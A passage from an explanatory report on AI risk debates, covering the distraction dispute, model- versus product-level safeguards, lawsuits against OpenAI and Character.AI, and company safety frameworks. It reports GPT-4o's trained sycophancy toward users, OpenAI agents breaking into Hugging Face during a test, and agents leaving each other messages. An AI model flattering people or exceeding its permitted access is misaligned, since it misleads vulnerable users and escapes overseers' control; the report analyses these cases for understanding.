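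The statement makes two complaints, one about attention and one about blame. The four thought it dangerous for people to distract themselves with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. They also wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and Nguyen and colleagues made a similar argument about "rogue" agents three years later. One complaint could be right without the other, since someone could pay full attention to present harms and still blame the machine for them.

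FLI answered on its website that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. Mitchell was not persuaded, and told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The journal *Nature* sided with the critics that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk, it said, also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while others go unheard. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that company laboratories publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

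### Checking the argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this charge from the press and from blogs and turned them into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate the debate on policy while arguing for self-regulation.
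3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that might exist one day.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harm. There is reason to check their answers carefully, because one of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, which published the letter attacked in the 2023 statement.

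Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, which is plausible, since ChatGPT came out months before the letter. They also point out that people can worry about extinction without thinking anyone should build all-powerful AI. This point is weaker, because people who hear those worries may still conclude that someone should build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI regardless, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Fear of AI therefore helped start at least one large AI company, though this doesn't show that fear caused the boom of 2023.

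AI executives are prominent in the debate, but academics and campaigners also signed the best-known public statement on extinction. Tobacco and energy executives had great influence over policy while playing down the risks of their products, so executives don't need talk of extinction to gain influence, though such talk may still help them.

Neither side has much evidence about how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called his company's inaccurate AI images of historical people "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, which suggests that companies attend to present harms when their brand is at stake. They add that frightening people about the future is risky for a company, because frightened voters might demand regulation now.

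They use California as their example of the effect on legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Those examples are out of date, since he signed a different law on catastrophic risk in September 2025 and one on companion chatbots two weeks later. The newer laws support the paper's argument better than the veto did, because they show one government acting on both kinds of harm within a month.

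Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and a large danger can make people look harder at the smaller ones that might lead to it. They rely on Grunewald (2023). *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown. However, funding might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, so there could still have been some distraction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may help with present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

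They conclude that the claims behind the charge are largely unsupported. That seems fair, but their evidence is mostly examples and alternative explanations, so it can't rule out a moderate amount of distraction.

### Three experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third included 4,800 Americans.

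Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

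Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group.

| What people rated | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
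| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many, a few would probably look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, both results for existential harm remain significant, and so does the first experiment's +0.18 for present harms. Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it and, if anything, made them slightly more worried about AI's present harms.

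The drop of 0.42 is the only result in the table that the critics would have predicted. After the adjustment, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment found a small rise instead. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a difference between countries could explain the mismatch, but chance seems more likely.

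In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

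That is too strong. Survey respondents can rate every danger ten out of ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. Voters could worry about both dangers equally while ministers spent all their time on one. The critics were also thinking of years of coverage and lobbying, which five headlines can't reproduce. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people less concerned about bias or job losses, but *Nature* was mostly criticising companies and governments.

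### Newspapers, governments and researchers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles that described negative effects of AI, from 27 countries and published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) raised risks to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9% raised legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% raised existential risks, which in this study included loss of control and misalignment. An article could count towards several categories.

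These figures are approximate. The researchers could not include most of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and missing pages, and they used a language model to sort the rest. When they checked a sample by hand, the model had put about 15% of the items in a plainly wrong category. The figures also don't show how coverage would have looked without the letter and the statements that followed it. But a topic that appears in one article in fourteen does not dominate the news. Critics concerned about AI's use of energy and water have a better case than those concerned about jobs, since only 1.9% of articles mentioned environmental risks.

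*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists emphasize tangible harms to society more than researchers do. Misinformation, for example, is more prominent in the news than in the research literature, where it ranks seventh among categories of risk.

Governments gave existential risk a prominent place at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says they had moved away from it by the Paris summit in February 2025, and welcomes the change because resources are limited. That reasoning supports the critics in one respect, because it assumes governments have to ration attention. The shift also suggests that the 2023 discussions had no lasting influence on governments.

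Researchers seem to have divided into separate communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. People who study deceptive models are therefore mostly not researchers who gave up studying bias to do so. The two communities may still compete for grants and new students, which co-authorship data can't show. The topics on which companies choose to publish research also affect whether concern about misalignment distracts from present harm.

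Talk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less than its critics fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on it have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the story to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

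### The reverse charge

Some people who worry about catastrophe think that attention to present harm distracts from catastrophic risk. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial within weeks, objecting to critics who want to push existential risk "aside, or into the distant future". *Big bang, low bar*, a later version of this reply, takes its title from the principle that the larger a possible catastrophe is, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

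Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people in a given year. That is an average of 800,000 deaths, about two-thirds of the 1.2 million people who die in road crashes each year, and nobody thinks road safety is a distraction. A mistake about bias can also be corrected later, at least for future applicants, whereas Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond to a hostile superintelligence.

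Nobody knows whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and at one in ten million the average falls to 800 deaths. The principle shows that critics can't dismiss a danger merely because it is unlikely, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend.

A critic could answer that reducing everyday carelessness will also prevent catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI can destroy humanity only if people are reckless, malicious or foolish, so society can reduce that risk by tackling faults it already has good reason to tackle. There is a lot of truth in this, as the unused monitors at OpenAI showed. But Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most. A company that thought only about biased hiring software would have no obvious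 reason to check whether its AI agents were leaving each other messages.

The evidence that concern about present harm distracts from future misalignment is no better than the evidence for the opposite claim. Newsom's 2024 veto might be an example, because he argued that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could prove just as disruptive. But he also worried about burdening California's AI companies, which is unrelated to concern about present harms. Similarly, governments at the Paris summit that wanted economic growth had a reason to drop the subject of extinction, whatever they thought about discrimination.

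### Attempts to join the two camps

Evidence might eventually help the camps agree if their dispute is about predictions, but it would do less if the dispute is about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists on this topic differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

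This is only mildly encouraging, because an earlier project put opposing experts through months of structured discussion and produced little agreement. An optimist about AI also differs from Gebru, who thinks that AI is doing serious harm now. Her objection is partly about values, since the 2023 statement condemns longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority) as a dangerous ideology.

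People who disagree on this question can still cooperate if they want the same measures. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued for discussing both kinds of harm, and thought that work on present problems could also help prevent extinction. In their 2023 statement, Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. Both measures would also help people who fear misalignment.

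In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tried to widen the meaning of "AI safety". They reviewed the published research and found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers with their input. They warned that tying safety to extinction could put off researchers who doubt the extinction forecasts and turn them against useful safety measures.

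Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety research are. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach, while safety papers were somewhat more likely to connect the two fields' concerns.

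The 95.4% figure probably overstates the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also covers papers that had no reason to mention those tensions, such as work on how robots cope with noisy sensors. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that tries to bring social science into the field, so they may have missed some of the best examples of cooperation.

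The 59 connecting papers are more informative about where cooperation works. Many use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to address an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. None deals with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. This gap matters in practice because safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups, a problem that a team measuring only toxicity would miss.

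They found even less shared work on what happens when many AI systems interact, with only six of the 163 papers. Safety researchers have an obvious interest in the subject after the Hugging Face break-in. Ethics researchers have a reason to study it too, because if hundreds of employers screen applicants with systems built on the same model, an applicant whom the model wrongly marks down could be rejected by all of them.

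## Risks of the model and risks of the product

A bias in a hiring model is a model-level risk because it affects applicants wherever employers use the model. A badly chosen pass mark is a product-level risk because it affects only applicants to the employer that chose it.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar split between two kinds of safety work. Engineers usually assess a machine in the setting where people will use it, so for a self-driving car they consider road layout, speed limits and weather. People who work on the most capable AI models more often study dangers that don't depend on one setting, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

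### From training to complaints

Suppose a company builds a homework chatbot for teenagers. It chooses the training data, trains a model on it, then trains the model further with rewards for good answers. Before release, it tests the model's capabilities, including ones unrelated to homework, such as planning a cyberattack. All this work concerns the model, and would matter just as much if the company sold the model to a bank.

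The company then builds a product around the model. It writes a system prompt that tells the model to explain each step and not just give the answer. It adds filters, usually smaller programs that check users' messages and the model's answers. It asks users their age, advertises to parents, watches accounts for signs of trouble, and hires people to deal with complaints.

| Layer | Level | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
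|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model | Dangerous knowledge that the model doesn't need | Knowledge that a user pastes in or the model looks up |
| Reward | Model | Bad habits, such as flattery or helping with crimes | Habits that the people or programs giving the ratings like or fail to notice |
| Capability tests | Model | The company's ignorance of a danger | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
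| System prompt | Product | Behaviour that is wrong for this product but fine in others | Strong habits from training |
| Filters | Product | Requests and answers that are recognisably harmful | Harm spread over many innocent-looking messages |
| Age checks | Product | Children using a product meant for adults | Harm to adults |
| Marketing | Product | False expectations about what the product can do | Anything the model does |
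| Monitoring | Product | Patterns that show up only across many conversations | Harm that is over before anyone looks |
| Response to complaints | Product | Problems that nobody predicted | Harm that users don't notice or don't report |

Product-level fixes are usually faster, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes but may need weeks to retrain a model. But they help only the users of that product. If the bank's chatbot runs on the same model, a better homework prompt doesn't help the bank's customers.

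Misuse, negligence and misalignment can each be addressed in the model or in the product. To prevent misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse criminal requests, or it can check who is opening an account and close criminals' accounts. To deal with a misaligned agent, the developer can change the rewards used in training, or the company using the agent can withhold passwords the agent doesn't need. A company can be negligent with a model by skipping a capability test, or with a product by ignoring complaints. Someone who prioritizes misuse therefore still has to decide whether to work on models or on products.

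### What the model can't see

*AI safety is not a model property* makes the case for working outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions about misuse cannot be answered without knowing the setting. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project is due today and ask the reader to open a document. Office workers often send honest messages like this. The harmful part is the document, which the model never sees, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

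They make the same point about disinformation. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise news stories for a propagandist, who could then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is ordinary biology, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory.

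Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They want models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed sexual images made without a person's consent too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person has consented. A developer can still train its model to refuse all nude images, and many accept the resulting loss of legitimate uses, which is far smaller than the loss from refusing to write any emails.

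They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email providers can scan attachments and block known harmful links, whoever wrote the message. A company that runs a model can also review everything an account has done, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. For example, 300 emails to strangers about an urgent deadline, all with the same link, are good evidence of a crime, even though a single such email would not be.

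Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers will look hard for this kind of misuse. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can retrain it and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds that criminals could use the model for hacking in ways it can't prevent, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool. The finding would also make the harm foreseeable, which could hurt the company in a negligence case. So they want outsiders to lead the testing.

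The argument works well for crimes that people can split into innocent-looking parts, as the hackers who used Claude for spying did in 2025. It is weaker for agents, which often have far more context than a chatbot did in 2024. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has carried out every step of the crime, so a developer could train it to recognise the pattern and stop. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking.

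### Dangers that travel with the model

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, recommends deciding case by case where each safeguard should go. The argument for building some safeguards into the model is strongest when other people can copy the model. Filters, age checks and monitoring work only while a company runs the model on its own computers, so a published or stolen copy comes without them.

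A copied model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can easily remove them. Knowledge that the model never learned may be harder to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. However, they could use the information when someone included it in the prompt, so the method gives little protection against a person who already has the right documents.

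A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, which makes tests before release especially important for open models. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much danger an open model adds, given the tools criminals can already get. In 2024, they and other researchers concluded that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The conclusion about software probably wouldn't hold for an open model that could hack as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

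An agent can also do harm before it becomes a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when there were no customers to vet or advertisements to correct. A law that covered only products on sale would have applied too late to prevent the attack. This gap strengthens Korzekwa's case against using product safety as the model for governing AI.

OpenAI's unused monitors might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in doesn't show that safety depends mainly on the model. The word "product" is too narrow for everything outside the model that affects safety, because a test environment needs passwords, monitors and people who respond to alarms.

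### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. Most of the details come from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025.

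The problem began in the model. During training, GPT-4o wrote answers, and OpenAI scored them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked good individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

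For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Raising the weight on approval in training from 20% to 30% looks harmless, because the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. Raising it again, to 40%, makes training favour flattery.

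OpenAI then tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. No malicious user was involved in this case, so it is a fairly clear example of what a company can miss when its strictest checks are for misuse.

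Expert testers also talked to the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI also tested the new version on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. Although this was a test of the product, it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal: whether users were pleased, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model was sycophantic.

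OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against its testers' vague doubts, and it chose to release the update. It later called this product-level decision "the wrong call". OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they expected.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, a product-level fix to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday, to remove the behavior itself, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

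ChatGPT's memory is a product feature that lets the model use information from a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI found cases in which memory made the model's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. Someone who tested the model without memory would have missed those cases.

OpenAI also said that it hadn't focused enough on people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A flattering programming assistant may be just annoying, but flattery can be dangerous for someone who is considering suicide or losing touch with reality. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if users liked the new version.

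The sycophancy was misalignment if, as OpenAI says, the company didn't intend it. It is less clear whether the company was also negligent. The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. However, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the company could have written a test for it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts often have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product in law, because strict liability for defective products applies only if it does. US courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in books and films as products, so a company can argue that a chatbot's answers aren't products either. Courts rarely need to decide whether a failure came from the model or from the product built on it.

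Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also sued its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She set aside the company's free speech defence because she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

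The claims against Google are particularly relevant to companies that build models and let others turn them into products. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on chatbots at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google helped build its models into the app. In US law, a company that supplies a part is generally liable if the part itself is defective. It can also be liable if it was substantially involved in fitting the part into a product and this made the product defective. A company that makes good brakes isn't liable merely because a carmaker installs them badly. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a part, so a model developer can't assume that only the company selling the app will be liable.

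Her distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to sycophancy. Each flattering sentence is expression, but a trained tendency to flatter everyone seems more like a design choice. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or appeal court decided the question.

In trying to get three suits over the Florida State University shooting dismissed, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

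### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman personally. The suit has ten counts, including strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains allegations about nearly every layer of ChatGPT:

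- **Testing:** OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and spent one week on safety tests that needed months.
- **Age checks:** The free version had none, and the paid version asked for users' ages without verifying them.
- **Parental controls:** They worked only if a family chose to link the parent's and child's accounts, and even then parents received alerts only in limited situations.
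- **Marketing:** Advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's health, without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic to keep people talking, because longer conversations bring in subscriptions and training data. In its account of the April update, OpenAI instead describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of training.

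The complaint is weak where it quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The quotation appears in a passage about several people who came to harm, including Adam Raine. But OpenAI was describing the update that it began to release on 24 April, and Raine had died on 11 April.

Allan Brooks's case is better evidence for Florida. Brooks, who had never finished high school, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was real, ChatGPT assured him that it was. The Florida Attorney General cites an analysis of his chats by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, which found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The conversations took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. The earlier version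 was apparently capable of extreme sycophancy too, so restoring it didn't solve the problem.

This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, but Florida may not have to prove intent, because a design can be defective even if nobody intended the defect. To collect penalties under the state's consumer protection law, Florida has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

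Much of the case so far has been about which court should hear it. OpenAI had moved it to federal court by mid-July (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over claims under state consumer law, even those that relied on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*).

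On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations, and that it objects to the chatbot's first-person language. These requests concern the product, but Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. It cites the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving agents, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems, to support this. The injunction request was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

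### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of the suits are identical. The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful.

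The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and has given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They say the company created a false appearance of safety by claiming 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app and by making an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Like Florida, they treat the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making people dependent on it.

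The suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, the company could be liable for what happens before a product reaches any customer.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. These protections may help future users, but they don't address claims about what teenagers experienced before August. No court appears to have ruled on any of the eight suits by early December.

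As with California's similar claim, false advertising may be easier to prove than carelessness, but a company can fix it by dropping the false statement. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe and changed nothing else, its advertisements would be more honest, but its users would be in the same danger.

The states' claims about unfair practices and Florida's claims about negligence and defective design could go further, because a court might order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. But better age checks, for example, would protect only children who use ChatGPT, not those who use the same model through another company's app. Those children would benefit only if OpenAI also changed the model or the other company added its own checks.

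## How companies and governments divide their safety work

The states suing OpenAI complain mostly about its products, but the safety research that leading AI companies publish concentrates on models before release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (which produces text or images) for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities.

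### What researchers publish

Strauss and colleagues looked for research on safety and reliability by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half the papers. They then used language models to reject around two-thirds of the rest and to put each of the remaining 1,178 papers into one of eight categories.

Company research had moved towards alignment and testing. Even among the testing papers, only about 15 to 35% dealt in any depth with systems already in use. Companies published little on policy or on how their products affect users, and work on the safety of AI agents was absent. Universities had come to do almost all the research on bias.

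The study's categories mix work on misalignment with work on misuse, so this result doesn't show that companies are choosing one over the other. The alignment category includes training a model to be helpful and harmless, so a paper on teaching a chatbot to refuse bomb-making requests could count as alignment. Work on misuse is also spread across other categories, such as privacy and security. The study is much better evidence about the choice between models and products.

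Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for eight high-stakes subjects. They adjusted the counts for authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
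| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The reported totals are 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's papers on generative AI. None of the papers on persuasion and related behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them, although families were already suing over both.

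The 4% sounds worse than it is, because it is a share of all generative AI papers, including those about making models faster or cheaper. High-stakes subjects make up roughly a sixth of the safety papers, judging by the proportion of papers on each subject that the study counts as safety research, which is still not a lot. The search may also have missed some work. For example, its terms for medicine included "hospital" and "clinician", and it would not have counted a paper on diagnosis that used none of the terms.

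Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harm. A company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its own chatbot is addictive, but universities don't sell chatbots and did only slightly better. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety overall, 16% against 12% for universities. The study's third explanation, that only the companies can see how people use their products, fits the universities better.

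The study can't show how companies divide their money or staff, because published papers are a poor measure of effort. Only four papers in the collection deal with moderation and filtering, yet the big chatbot companies all filter their products' output. A company that improves a filter after a complaint has little reason to write a paper about it, and publishing one might help attackers. It could also employ hundreds of people to review suspicious accounts without publishing anything.

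Other companies can't copy unpublished safety work, and outsiders can't check it. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give vetted researchers access to records of how their systems behave in use, and to receive some protection from lawsuits in return. They compare this to the law on suspicious payments, which requires banks to report them and shields banks that do so in good faith.

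*Brainrot* (2026) examined the priorities of AI companies and of papers at AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, and argues that both overlook addiction and deskilling (the loss of skills that people hand over to AI). It also found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern in building generative AI from the start. This could still be consistent with the earlier finding that companies had left research on bias to universities, because a company can train its model not to produce hate speech without studying whether the model treats job applicants unequally.

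*Whose Safety?* (2026) is far larger, with 69,290 papers. It has separate categories for ethics and fairness, reliability, and the safety of the most capable models. The last category combines misalignment, misuse and loss of control because these are the risks that trigger action under companies' safety frameworks. The study therefore can't show how researchers divide their time between misuse and misalignment.

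### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build their frameworks around thresholds of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, a model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and precautions against model theft.

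OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table compares both with Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Misuse | Misalignment | Everyday product harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, and hacking; the legal framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons, and manipulation | AI that improves itself; the legal framework adds loss of control | Left to other policies |
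| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by AI that people rely on heavily; AI that automates research | Left to its usage policy and its research on social effects |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and manipulation | AI that could get round human oversight; AI that speeds up or automates AI research | Left to Google's wider rules on responsible AI |

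AI that automates research does not fit perfectly in the misalignment column. All three companies worry about it partly because it could quickly produce more capable systems, which would also make misuse more dangerous.

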